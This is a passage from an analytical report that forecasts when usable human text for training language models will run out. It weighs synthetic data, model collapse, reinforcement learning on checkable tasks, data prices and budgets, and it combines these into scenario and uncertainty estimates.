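p(1 − p)/n × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/6 × p(1 − p)/n

The variance is at most about 1.64 times that of the human sample alone, however many rounds follow. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) cites Dey and Donoho's 2024 study of this limit, *Universality of the π²/6 pathway in avoiding model collapse*.

Whether the accumulated collection has "collapsed" depends on the definition, and *Context Collapse* (2026) mentions a review that found eight definitions. Under one, collapse means losing rare parts of the human data, which accumulation prevents here. Under a stricter one, any increase in error counts as collapse, including the extra 64% here. More importantly for a forecast, the synthetic documents in this example add nothing useful. They prevented no loss that would have occurred with the human documents alone, and they added some noise,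 so avoiding collapse is not enough to extend the supply of text.

Later work has not settled how much human data is enough to prevent collapse. In October 2024, Dohmatob and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on children's stories and reported that collapse could occur even when only 1% of the training text was synthetic. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes arguments that accumulation only delays collapse, and that each generation may need fresh human data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports a proof that a high enough proportion of real data keeps training stable. *ForTIFAI* (2025) tested a situation closer to practice, in which the training set grew at every stage while the share of real data fell from 100% to about 15% over six stages. It counted how many generations passed before performance dropped below a threshold.

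The large experiments are reassuring about a single generation of training on synthetic data. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of collapse with rewritten text, though their textbook mixtures did show some of the predicted harm. Nobody has run many generations at that scale. Rewriters introduce errors, and the examples published by Roberts and colleagues include arithmetic mistakes and invented details. Developers can keep these errors from building up by rewriting the original human documents each time instead of earlier rewrites, though this is harder with new crawls because they include AI-written web pages.

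Collapse is therefore a reason to keep human text in the mixture, but only weak evidence that synthetic data will fail altogether. It also explains why checking matters, since a program that discards incorrect outputs adds information to the next training set that the model's random choices did not provide.

### Practice on tasks a program can check

In reinforcement learning, a model might write 16 attempts at the same maths problem, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the choices in the successful attempts and less likely to repeat those in the failed ones. The model wrote all the text itself, so the new information comes from the program's checks.

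A pass or fail verdict carries little information. If the model succeeds with probability p, one verdict conveys on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits

The table shows this amount and the chance that 16 attempts include at least one success and one failure, since attempts can be compared only when both occur.

| Chance of success | Bits per verdict | Chance of a mixed result in 16 attempts |
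|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | over 99% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 81% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 2% |

Suppose a developer has 1 million tasks and the model makes 16 attempts at each, using 10,000 tokens per attempt. The model writes 160 billion tokens, but the pass-or-fail verdicts on its attempts contain at most 16 million bits, or 2 megabytes, of information. At a loss of 2 nats per token, the same number of human-written tokens would contain about 58 gigabytes of information that the model had failed to predict.

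The comparison understates the value of practice. Most of the unpredictable detail in human text, such as which name appears in a news story, is of little use, while a verdict shows which line of reasoning works. A checker also provides more than one bit if it reports which tests a program failed. Even so, the comparison gives forecasters a reason not to count 160 billion tokens of attempts as 160 billion tokens of human text.

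When models train on checkable tasks, the limit becomes the supply of useful tasks rather than text. Once a model solves a problem 99% of the time, it learns as little from having another attempt checked as it does on a problem it solves 1% of the time. The developer then needs harder problems, each with a reliable checker. If the checker accepts wrong answers, training rewards the model for producing them.

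Board games avoid this shortage. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so it always had an opponent of its own strength, and the rules of the game decided who won. AlphaGeometry, which Villalobos and colleagues also cite, learned entirely from synthetic geometry problems. In mathematics and programming, software can generate many tasks and check the answers. A program that checks a historical argument or legal advice is much harder to write.

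In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues considered it unclear whether these gains would extend to subjects without a checker. The scores Kaplan published give some reason for optimism, since o1 and o3 did better than GPT-4.5 on a broad index despite having a higher loss. But a single index can't show how much of the gain came from maths and code, and the models also differed in other ways.

Methods such as checking one's own work or breaking a problem into steps could plausibly help in many subjects. But practice at maths will not teach a model unrelated facts, such as what happened at a particular court hearing, because that information is not in the task or the checker. Gains were similarly uneven in a pretraining experiment by Roberts and colleagues. Replacing all the human text with rewrites cut the loss on maths from 1.33 to 0.80 and on code from 1.04 to 0.53, but accuracy on general question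 answering fell from 61.9% to 59.4%. The experiment did not involve reinforcement learning, so it is only a reason not to assume that gains in maths and code carry over everywhere.

Practice can therefore keep capabilities rising after the text runs out, especially in subjects where answers can be checked reliably. It doesn't add to the stock of human text, but it lowers the pretraining share, f, in the demand formula.

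### What synthetic data costs to generate

Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter of the generator, and training on it takes about 6 per parameter of the new model. If the developer keeps only a share a of the outputs, the cost of generation relative to training is

(2NG/a)/(6N) = NG/(3aN)

NG is the number of parameters in the generator and N is the number in the model being trained. For mixture-of-experts models, both should include only active parameters.

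| Case | NG/N | Share kept | Generation cost relative to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small rewriter, as in the 22-billion-parameter run | 0.08 | 100% | 3% |
| Model writes its own text | 1 | 100% | 33% |
| Model attempts tasks and trains only on successes | 1 | 10% | 330% |

Roberts and colleagues also count the operations needed to read the source document, which doubles the total if the source is as long as the rewrite. The operation count can still understate the chip time needed, because chips often spend part of their time waiting for memory while they generate text. Training on each synthetic token several times reduces the compute spent on generation relative to training.

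Generating synthetic text with a small rewriter takes less compute than training on it. Rewriting 100 trillion human tokens 32 times, as in the megadoc experiment, would produce about 1,800 trillion synthetic tokens. An 8-billion-parameter rewriter would need about 8 × 10^25 FLOP to read the sources and write these tokens. On the central path, a developer has about 4.4 × 10^27 FLOP for pretraining in May 2029. If it trained once on all the synthetic text as well as the 300 trillion tokens already planned, its model could be only one-seventh of the planned size, so most developers would stop well before 32 rewrites.

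### Values for the forecast

The table lists the ceiling g for a frontier developer. The dates are calculated from the central demand path, with the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens multiplied by 1 + g. This multiplication assumes that the gain applies on top of the existing credit for repeated passes, as it did in the megadoc experiment.

| Case | g | Exhaustion date | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
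| Low | 0 | May 2029 | Qin and colleagues' extrapolation to large models |
| Central | 0.25 | September 2029 | About half the gain from 32 plain rewrites |
| High | 0.8 | Spring 2030 | Megadocs with inserted reasoning |

The central value is a judgement, set at half the measured gain because the rewriter in that experiment was much stronger than the model it helped, and because 32 rewrites would take too much training compute at the frontier. The 10% gain that Roberts and colleagues measured on DCLM is within the range, though their rewriter had also been trained on far more text than the model it helped. All of these results would have to hold on datasets thousands of times larger, so the low case deserves substantial weight.

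Under the central ceiling, synthetic tokens have an average value of at most 0.25 if a developer generates one for every human token, and at most 0.025 if it generates ten. Generating more therefore soon stops helping, and the date moves later only if better methods raise the ceiling.

Published training sets may already include synthetic tokens. A forecaster who subtracts these tokens from demand and also adds them to the stock counts them twice.

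## Adding prices, budgets and incentives

The forecast has so far treated text as a fixed stock that developers use for free until it runs out. Developers could also pay for more text, whether it already exists or has to be written. If the forecast replaces the fixed stock with a supply curve, which gives the amount of text available at each price, text gets more expensive instead of running out on a single date. The forecaster then has to estimate when additional text will cost more than it is worth.

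### The cheapest mix of text and compute

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, called for scaling laws that divide a budget of money, instead of compute, between acquiring text and training on it. The cost-aware allocation by Bryant and Liu does this. A developer chooses the number of parameters N, distinct tokens U and processed tokens D that minimise loss within

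budget = pU × U + pC × 6ND

Here pU is the price of one distinct token and pC is the price of one operation. The loss comes from their formula with separate terms for undercapacity, undertraining and overfitting. At the best allocation, the last dollar spent on each input lowers the loss equally:

(∂L/∂N)/(pC × 6D) = (∂L/∂U)/pU = (∂L/∂D)/(pC × 6N)

If a dollar of new text lowered the loss more than a dollar of compute, the developer could get a better model for the same money by buying more text and less compute. Rearranging the second equality gives a rule for the split:

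spending on text / spending on compute = (δ × overfitting) / (β × undertraining)

Here δ and β are the formula's exponents for distinct and processed tokens.

Bryant and Liu work through an example with a fixed budget equal to 10^22 FLOP. If $1 buys 10^18 FLOP, a round figure assumed from here on, the budget is $10,000.

| Price per million tokens | Parameters | Distinct tokens | Passes | Loss | Share spent on text |
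|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 5.2 billion | 320 billion | 1 | 2.14 | 0% |
| $0.01 | 4.4 billion | 120 billion | 2.7 | 2.14 | 12% |
| $1 | 1.2 billion | 6.3 billion | 80 | 2.30 | 63% |
| $10 | 210 million | 860 million | 1,250 | 2.66 | 86% |

At $1 per million tokens, the developer spends $6,300 on text and about $3,600 on compute. With δ = 1 and β = 0.28, the rule implies the overfitting term is about half the size of the undertraining term. Bryant and Liu chose the overfitting constants for illustration, and their formula assumes that extra passes do no harm, so the figures of 80 and 1,250 passes indicate the direction of the effect but are not recommended values.

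A price of $1 is high here only because the models are small. Training the 5.2-billion-parameter model on a million tokens costs about 3 cents in compute. On the central demand path, the largest model has 2.5 trillion active parameters in May 2029, and training it on a million tokens costs $15. Text that costs much less than $15 per million tokens would hardly affect the budget for such a model.

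### What a million tokens costs

Developers rarely publish what they pay, and most contracts do not specify a number of tokens. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) compiles the reported terms of 24 deals. Converting these terms to a common unit requires some guesses, which the table lists.

| Material | Price per million tokens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled web text | almost nothing | developers collect it without paying the writers |
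| Rewrites by an 8-billion-parameter model | $0.03 | compute to read the source and write the new text |
| Tasks for reinforcement learning | $1 to $13 | $200 to $2,000 per task, 160 million tokens of attempts |
| Text from a flagship model | $15 | what xAI charged for Grok 4's output in August 2025 |
| Forum posts | $60 a year | Google pays Reddit $60 million a year; assumes 1 trillion tokens |
| Books bought in shops | $170 | assumes $15 a copy |
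| News archive | $25,000 | OpenAI pays News Corp over $250 million for five years; assumes 10 billion tokens |
| Books, court settlement | $34,000 | about $3,000 per book |
| Books, licensed | $57,000 | Microsoft pays HarperCollins $5,000 per title |
| Encyclopaedia | $640,000 | $32 million for 40 million words |

All the book prices are based on a length of 70,000 words, or 87,500 tokens, the length Kandpal and Raffel give for a typical novel. The encyclopaedia is the 15th edition of the Britannica, and its cost excludes printing. The licences cover different rights. News Corp's is exclusive and OpenAI pays part of it in credits for its services, while Google has to keep paying Reddit for access.

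In its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved Anthropic's payment of $1.5 billion for 482,460 books that the company had downloaded from pirate libraries. The payment settled the authors' claims about past copying and did not buy a licence. The authors kept any claims about the output of Anthropic's models and about conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. At 87,500 tokens each, the books contain about 42 billion tokens. Adding them all to a stock of 100 trillion tokens would delay exhaustion by about six hours on the central path.

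The price of books depends heavily on the law. Before the settlement, the judge then in charge of the case ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but keeping pirated copies was not, according to Record of Record's *Bartz v. Anthropic fairness hearing*. Under that ruling, a developer can buy and scan a $15 book instead of paying $5,000 for a licence. But the settlement set no precedent, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*, and another court could decide differently. The notice to authors put possible damages at $200 to $150,000 per book, and the upper figure equals $1.7 million per million tokens.

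Tasks need a different unit because the model's own attempts produce most of the text. Barber and Denain interviewed people at environment companies and AI developers for Epoch AI's newsletter. They report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task and, rarely, $20,000. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) assumes that each task is used in five training runs, with 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens in each run. That is 160 million tokens, which would cost $2,400 at Grok 4's prices, more than most tasks cost.

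### Paying people to write

A developer could also commission new text. Villalobos and colleagues considered 10 million people writing 40 words a minute for 8 hours a day. Each would write 19,200 words a day, or 7 million a year, and together they would write 70 trillion words (about 88 trillion tokens). The researchers put the wages at hundreds of billions of dollars. At $300 billion, or $30,000 per writer, the price is

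$300 billion / 87.5 trillion tokens ≈ $3,400 per million tokens

Kandpal and Raffel's estimate is half as high, at about $1,700. They assume a rate of only 30 words a minute but a wage of $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries.

Both figures are too low for useful prose. The first assumes that people type without pausing to think and work 365 days a year. A writer on the same salary who finished 1,000 words a day for 250 days a year would cost $96,000 per million tokens. The Britannica's editors and contributors cost more than six times as much.

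Even if all 88 trillion tokens bought at the low price were usable, they would nearly double the stock of distinct text but delay exhaustion by only about a year. They would cost $300 billion, more than 60 times as much as the pretraining run that would use up the existing stock on the central path. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that commissioning could be worthwhile for small amounts of particular kinds of data, but probably not for general pretraining.

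### When fresh text becomes worth buying

A frontier developer already has access to most of the free text, so it pays only for additional data. Bryant and Liu show that owning data changes the developer's total bill but not the condition for buying more, which is that a new token must be worth its price.

That worth follows from V, the benefit of training on one more token relative to spending the same compute on a larger model. When V is 1, the token only repays the cost of training on it. Adding a price for text to the Chinchilla formula, and assuming that the model reads each token m times without any loss of value, gives

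highest price worth paying = (V − 1) × 6Nm × pC

The table applies this to the central path with three passes. It assumes that V is 1 at the exhaustion date, that all further compute goes into larger models, and that the price of compute stays the same.

| Date | Active parameters | V | Highest price per million tokens | Compute cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2029 | 2.5 trillion | 1.0 | $0 | $4.5 billion |
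| May 2030 | 8 trillion | 1.5 | $76 | $15 billion |
| May 2031 | 27 trillion | 2.3 | $630 | $49 billion |
| May 2032 | 90 trillion | 3.5 | $4,000 | $160 billion |

On these assumptions, buying ordinary books in shops becomes worthwhile in the second half of 2030, and paying for hastily typed prose becomes worthwhile in 2032, when a single training run would cost $160 billion. The Decoder reports that OpenAI expects to spend nearly $440 billion on all its training by the end of the decade, so a single run of that size is hard to imagine soon afterwards. Cheaper chips would make the run more affordable, but they would also lower the highest price worth paying for text by the same proportion, because developers can buy compute instead.

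Developers already pay far more than these prices for licensed books and news. The formula estimates the value of an average token of general text, whereas a licence may also give developers specialised knowledge, the right to show articles to users, or protection from a lawsuit.

### What laboratories spend

OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025, including roughly $19 billion on research and development, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). It expected training to cost over $9 billion that year and up to $19 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* gives a forecast for training data spending of $500 million a year, falling to $200 million. That forecast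 may come from documents written in 2024, before the market for tasks grew rapidly. At face value, $500 million is 3% to 6% of OpenAI's expected annual training costs.

Anthropic's share is probably higher. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use. In September 2025 the company reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on task environments in the following year. That is about 8% of its annualized spending on research compute in the first half of 2026, although the two periods only partly overlap.

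The sellers' revenue suggests a similar scale. Beren Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which produce labelled data, each have yearly revenue of around $1 billion. He thinks spending on such data could plausibly be growing three- to fourfold a year, as fast as spending on compute. Mercor, which hires experts to write training material, had annualised revenue of about $450 million in 2025.

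Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that compute spending far exceeded data spending, and they expected the reverse if data became a bottleneck. That has not happened, which is some evidence that text is not yet the main constraint, although developers may be short of text but unable to buy much more. Most of the known growth in data spending is in tasks and expert work for the later stages of training, so it provides little evidence about the price of general text.

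### How buyers and sellers respond to scarcity

New suppliers can appear quickly in the market for tasks. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* counts more than 35 new companies selling environments. Some make copies of websites for about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Barber and Denain found that a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000.

Higher prices may do less to increase the supply of prose because the money often does not reach the people who write it. Only 7 of the 24 deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list pay the original creators. Google's payments to Reddit, for example, give Reddit a reason to stop other companies from collecting its users' posts for free, but they give those users no reason to write more.

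Higher prices can therefore reduce the free supply while increasing the paid supply. PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data* described owners trying to close off their data as early as 2024, although Wikipedia had placed few restrictions on the use of its data. The measured losses from blocked crawlers are still small, but owners could restrict future text more tightly as its price rises.

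Exclusive contracts also limit supply. Any number of developers can license and train on the same text without using it up, but an exclusive licence adds the text to only one buyer's stock and may remove it from everyone else's. Barber and Denain's sources say that exclusive task environments cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, so a seller who expects fewer than four buyers may earn more from an exclusive deal.

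Scarcity also makes research on data efficiency more valuable, but better methods can increase total use of text. For a fixed amount of compute, doubling data efficiency lowers the frontier demand for text by a factor of √2, or about 29%. Better models may then attract more customers and investment. If a developer responds by doubling its compute, its demand for text returns to its original level. Economists call this a rebound effect. Conversely, investors may cut budgets if a shortage of text makes larger training runs disappointing.

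Erdil and colleagues give another reason why data spending would follow compute spending. If a developer spends $2,400 of compute on each task, a badly designed $100 task wastes most of that money, so better tasks are worth paying for. In August 2025, they predicted that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Their company sells environments, and the prices that Barber and Denain collected are mostly lower than this prediction. The $2,400 figure also values compute at what customers pay for it. Anthropic keeps an estimated 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs. At a similar margin, the compute would cost about $360 per task, although $2,400 would still be the right figure for a developer that could have sold the capacity instead.

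### Whether investment will overcome the shortage

Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to put far more resources into synthetic data, other types of data and data efficiency as text became scarce, and to succeed. Developers' budgets are large enough to pay for a lot of research. A tenth of a $19 billion annual training budget would be $1.9 billion, several times the earlier forecast for OpenAI's data budget. Progress can also be fast, as Q Labs' tenfold gain on small models showed.

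But a method that works on 100 million tokens may fail on 100 trillion, and developers need expensive runs to find out. Research that starts only when prices rise could produce results after the text has run out. Developers can avoid some of this delay by starting early, and the large sums they already spend on tasks show that they don't wait until free text runs out.

Skilled labour is harder to expand. Barber and Denain's interviewees said finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. One founder called maintaining quality while scaling "the number one bottleneck". Contractors may use language models to write material that should come from their own expertise, and checking for this takes more expert time. Doubling the budget may therefore produce much less than twice as much good material in the first year.

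Buyers of text have a similar problem with quality. They can't judge a dataset without seeing it, but once they've seen it, they could copy it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that this makes it hard for honest sellers to prove their data is good. It also makes brokers necessary and keeps most deals slow and individually negotiated.

Copyright could have a much larger effect than any of these. If courts required developers to pay for all the web text they use, 100 trillion tokens would cost about $170 billion even at Kandpal and Raffel's low wage. For the 64 models in their own calculation, released from 2016 to 2024, paying people to write the training text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training. For 3 of the 10 companies they examined, that cost exceeded annual revenue. Developers who didn't pay would have to rely on openly licensed text, and the roughly 2 trillion tokens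 in Common Corpus are far fewer than developers already use.

Millidge doubts that spending on experts can drive progress indefinitely, because covering every human skill with hand-made examples and environments would be extremely expensive and slow. A commenter on his post argues that companies could repeatedly find the valuable skills their models lack, build data for them and train again, while the models automate more of the process. The commenter also asks what it would cost to do for every major occupation what companies now do for maths and coding. The disagreement depends largely on that cost, for which nobody in the discussion has an estimate.

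The forecasters' claim is most convincing for subjects with tasks whose answers can be checked, where money has already attracted suppliers and models have improved. It is much weaker for general text, because existing archives are small compared with the free web and new prose costs thousands of dollars per million tokens.

### Putting prices and research into the forecast

A simple supply curve uses an elasticity, ε, which is the percentage increase in usable text when the price rises by 1%:

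S(P) = S₀ × (P/P₀)^ε

S₀ is the stock available at the base price P₀. The exhaustion date then depends on the price.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas write that the elasticities between data and other inputs remain unmeasured. The elasticity of supply also appears to be unmeasured, but the quantities estimated earlier give a rough idea of it. If the price rose a hundredfold, from $15 to $1,500 per million tokens, books, papers and PDFs might add 5 trillion tokens to the 100 trillion available for free, which implies an elasticity of ln 1.05 / ln 100, or about 0.01. If a platform as large as Facebook also sold 40 trillion usable tokens of posts, the elasticity would be about 0.08. Above $3,400 per million tokens, supply could become much more elastic because developers could hire writers, so a single elasticity would not describe the whole supply curve.

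The research response needs three inputs. The first, r, is the extra yearly log growth in data efficiency caused by scarcity. The second is the delay before the new methods reach the largest training runs. The third, k, is the rebound, with k = 0 if developers keep their compute plans unchanged and k = 1 if additional compute cancels the whole saving. Once the new methods are in use, demand for text grows at

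gD − ½(1 − k)r

The factor of one half comes from the square-root rule. With no research delay, the timing rule becomes

t = [ln(S₀/D₀) + ε × ln(P/P₀)] / [gD − gS − ½(1 − k)r]

If there is a delay, the forecaster uses the old growth rate until the delay ends, then the new one for the remaining gap. The table starts from the central path in December 2026 and holds the stock constant. In every case with a research response, data efficiency grows an extra 1.5-fold a year, the most optimistic rate that the NanoGPT speedrun supports.

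| Response | Exhaustion date |
|---|---|
| None | May 2029 |
| Price rises a hundredfold, ε = 0.01 | June 2029 |
| Price rises a hundredfold, ε = 0.08 | December 2029 |
| Research, with no delay or rebound | August 2030 |
| Research, with no delay and half rebound | November 2029 |
| Research, with a two-year delay and no rebound | July 2029 |
| ε = 0.08, and research with a two-year delay and half rebound | March 2030 |

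A two-year delay reduces the gain from research to less than three months, down from fifteen. The two price rows show only how much text would be for sale. By the earlier estimate, general text would not be worth $1,500 per million tokens until late 2031, so developers have little reason to buy most of it before the free stock runs out.

For forecasts of an exhaustion date before 2030, an elasticity of 0.01 and no extra research response are reasonable central values. A forecaster who already assumes faster growth in data efficiency should include in r only the growth that scarcity adds. Prices and research matter more after exhaustion, when text is worth more and new methods have had time to reach the largest models.

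## Combining the parts and testing the forecast

A loop combines the separate estimates into one forecast by running them in order, once for each year. It compares the tokens the largest training run would use (D) with the tokens available (S) and stops when D reaches S.

```
December 2026:
  C   = 5e26     # compute of the largest training run, in FLOP
  f   = 0.5      # share of compute that goes to pretraining
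  rho = 120      # training tokens per active parameter
  U   = 105e12   # distinct usable human tokens
  m   = 3        # value of repeated passes
  g   = 0.25     # most that synthetic text can add
  e   = 1        # data efficiency / parameter efficiency

each following year:
  C = C * 3.3                      # project compute
  D = sqrt(rho * f * C / 6)        # choose the desired data
  U = U * 1.0                      # update the human stock
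  S = U * m * (1 + g)              # add repeats and synthetic text
  e = e * 1.0;  D = D / sqrt(e)    # apply efficiency gains
  if D >= S: stop                  # text ran out during this year
  add to U any text now worth its price
  after a delay, raise the growth of e   # research responds
```

Each input starts at its central estimate. U combines 100 trillion tokens of web text with 5 trillion from PDFs, books and papers. The baseline leaves out the last two steps because prices and research have little effect before the text runs out.

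With these values S is 105 × 3 × 1.25, or 394 trillion tokens, and D is √(10C).

| December | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens wanted | Tokens available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 71 trillion | 394 trillion |
| 2027 | 1.7 × 10^27 | 128 trillion | 394 trillion |
| 2028 | 5.4 × 10^27 | 233 trillion | 394 trillion |
| 2029 | 1.8 × 10^28 | 424 trillion | 394 trillion |

The curves cross in October 2029, the baseline date, because growing from 233 to 394 trillion tokens at 1.82-fold a year takes 0.88 years. The central demand path alone gave May 2029, and synthetic text accounts for most of the difference.

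### One change at a time

Each row changes one input and leaves the rest at baseline.

| Change | Years gained or lost | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 2-fold a year | +2.1 | November 2031 |
| Compute grows 5-fold a year | −0.7 | January 2029 |
| Fivefold overtraining (600 tokens per active parameter) | −1.3 | June 2028 |
| Training methods stretch the text fivefold | +2.7 | mid-2032 |
| Data efficiency gains 1.5-fold a year on parameter efficiency | +1.5 | April 2031 |
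| Synthetic text adds nothing (g = 0) | −0.4 | June 2029 |
| Synthetic text at high value (g = 0.8) | +0.6 | mid-2030 |
| Usable human text shrinks 10% a year | −0.4 | May 2029 |
| Half of the usable text becomes off limits | −1.2 | August 2028 |

The largest gain in the table is also the least likely to arrive in time. It assumes a method that gets five times as much out of the text without using more compute for each useful token. In experiments, strong weight decay combined with ensembles came close, but it needs so much compute that developers could not afford it at this scale until the mid-2030s. If the method saved compute as well as text, the delay would fall from 2.7 years to 1.3 under the square-root rule.

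Compute growth matters nearly as much, and estimates of it differ. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, the same as the baseline rate. In 2025 Epoch AI expected installed capacity to grow only 2.3-fold a year. If the largest training run grew at that rate, the text would last until early 2031.

The evidence on synthetic data favors a low value for g. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) tested models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on mixtures that were up to half synthetic. Performance stayed within 3% of the baseline when synthetic text made up no more than 20% of the mixture, and fell by 8% to 15% beyond 30%. If 20% were a firm limit and every synthetic token were as good as a human one, 80 human tokens would support a training set of 100, which is a g of 0.25.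 But the limit depends on the kind of text. Kang and colleagues found no such decline when rephrased web pages made up about a third of the mixture, though textbook-style text did raise the loss. Stanford HAI reads the research as showing that mixtures can speed up training five- to tenfold without improving the final model, which would save compute but leave g at zero.

The restricted-access rows cover the case where developers lose text they could otherwise use. If a ruling left them only the openly licensed text in Common Corpus, the exhaustion date would already have passed.

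The combined effect of the shifts differs from their sum. Fivefold overtraining alone makes the date 1.3 years earlier and the yearly data saving alone makes it 1.5 years later, so adding them suggests a small net delay. Running both through the loop gives March 2029, seven months before the baseline, because overtraining uses up much of the text before the yearly saving builds up.

### Three joint scenarios

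The scenarios below are illustrations of how the inputs combine. They carry no probabilities.

| Input | Early shortage | Adaptation | No exhaustion date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run, December 2026 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Growth of compute | 5-fold a year | 3.3-fold a year | 2-fold a year |
| Pretraining share | 50% | 50% | 50%, falling by a fifth each year |
| Tokens per active parameter | 540 | 120 | 120 |
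| Distinct human text | 105 trillion | 105 trillion | 105 trillion |
| Yearly change in human text | −10% | 0% | +4% |
| Value of repeated passes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Synthetic ceiling, g | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Yearly change in e | none | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Text bought as prices rise | none | none | none |
| Research response | none | a further 1.5-fold a year from December 2028, half lost to rebound | none |
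| Exhaustion date | autumn 2027 | September 2030 | none |

The early shortage starts from a training set of 150 trillion tokens, like the fast demand path.

In the scenario without an exhaustion date, demand grows by a factor of √(2 × 0.8/1.5) a year, or about 3.3%, while the stock of human text grows by 4%. This result holds only while those rates continue. After ten years, pretraining would receive about 5% of the compute. If its share then stopped falling and nothing else changed, the text would run out around 2058.

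### How uncertain the date is

Uncertainty about the stock of data alone spreads the forecast date over several years. The 90% interval that Villalobos and colleagues gave, 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, extends a factor of about 3.2 either side of its geometric midpoint. Demand that grows 2.4-fold a year covers that factor in 1.3 years, so the date is uncertain by plus or minus 1.3 years. Slower growth makes the date later and widens this range, to plus or minus 1.9 years at the baseline's 1.8-fold a year.

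To include the other inputs, a forecaster can write the timing rule as t = G/r, where G is the logarithm of today's ratio of stock to demand and r is the difference between their log growth rates. The next table gives half the width of each input's range in logarithms. Treating these ranges as 90% intervals is a judgement.

| Input | Range | Affects | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct web text | 30 to 400 trillion | G | 1.30 |
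| Value of repeated passes | 1.5 to 5 | G | 0.60 |
| Largest training set today | 45 to 150 trillion | G | 0.60 |
| Synthetic multiplier, 1 + g | 1 to 1.8 | G | 0.29 |
| Growth of compute | 2-fold to 5-fold | r | 0.23 |
| Yearly change in e | 0.8-fold to 1.5-fold | r | 0.16 |
| Yearly change in human text | −10% to +6% | r | 0.08 |

If the inputs are independent, their half-widths combine as the square root of the sum of squares. This gives G = 1.72 ± 1.58 and r = 0.60 ± 0.29. The chance that the text lasts more than t years is the chance that G − rt is above zero, which is easy to calculate if we treat G and r as normally distributed.

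The resulting 80% interval runs from September 2027 to late 2032. The 2024 forecast gave 2026 to 2032, so two and a half years of new evidence have moved the early end later but hardly narrowed the range. The 90% interval runs from early 2027 to early 2034. There is about a 4% chance that the largest training set has already passed the effective stock. Web text accounts for two-thirds of the variance in G, so a better count of usable pages would reduce the uncertainty in G more than a better estimate of any other input to G.

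Some inputs are correlated, however. A developer who filters strictly has less text and more reason to repeat it. Keeping 10% of the web and crediting five passes gives 0.5 tokens for each raw token, while keeping 40% and crediting 1.5 passes gives 0.6. Treating the share kept and the number of passes credited as independent therefore overstates the uncertainty. Combining the high values of both gives 2.0, which no developer is likely to achieve.

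Compute growth and data efficiency may also rise together, because researchers need large runs to learn which methods work at scale. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. If compute grows fivefold a year and e grows 1.5-fold, demand for text grows 1.83-fold a year, almost exactly the baseline rate, and the date stays in October 2029. Treating compute growth and data efficiency as independent would give this combination too little weight.

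### What a combined model can count twice

The gain from repeated passes is the easiest to count twice. The 300 trillion tokens in the 2024 forecast already include it, so multiplying that figure by three again would wrongly delay the baseline run-out date by 1.8 years. Books and papers could also be counted twice when the forecast adds purchased text. U already contains 5 trillion tokens of them, so the price step should add only text beyond that, though the error would be just one month.

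Adding measured algorithmic progress to the forecast causes larger errors. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues noted that the compute needed for a given performance was falling by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, while training sets were growing by 0.38 a year. They thought data efficiency might be improving fast enough to make up for the exhausted stock, but didn't know how much of the gain came from using less data. Subtracting one rate from the other would treat all saved compute as saved text. Even if the whole gain did save data, the square-root rule would put exhaustion in mid-2031, starting from their estimate of the stock and a 15-trillion-token training set in April 2024.

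Measured algorithmic progress also includes gains from better filters and synthetic text, because researchers compare models that differ in their training data as well as their methods. Forethought considers it plausible that better data accounts for a large fraction of the measured gains. A forecaster who raises U for filtering, raises g for rewriting and then subtracts all measured algorithmic progress counts both improvements twice.

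Entering each gain in only one place avoids counting it twice. A better filter changes U, and a better rewriter changes g. A gain belongs in e only if it was measured with the text unchanged, and any matching gain in parameter efficiency has to be subtracted first.

### How the 2022 and 2024 forecasts have done

Enough time has passed to check some of the earlier predictions.

| Forecast | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
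|---|---|---|
| 2022 | High-quality text runs out in 2024 | True by its own count of the stock |
| 2022 | Training sets grow 1.7-fold a year | About 2.1-fold, from the 2022 record to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
| 2022 | Low-quality text runs out in 2032 or 2040 | Too early to judge |
| 2022 | 20% chance that a lack of data significantly slows scaling by 2040 | Too early to judge |
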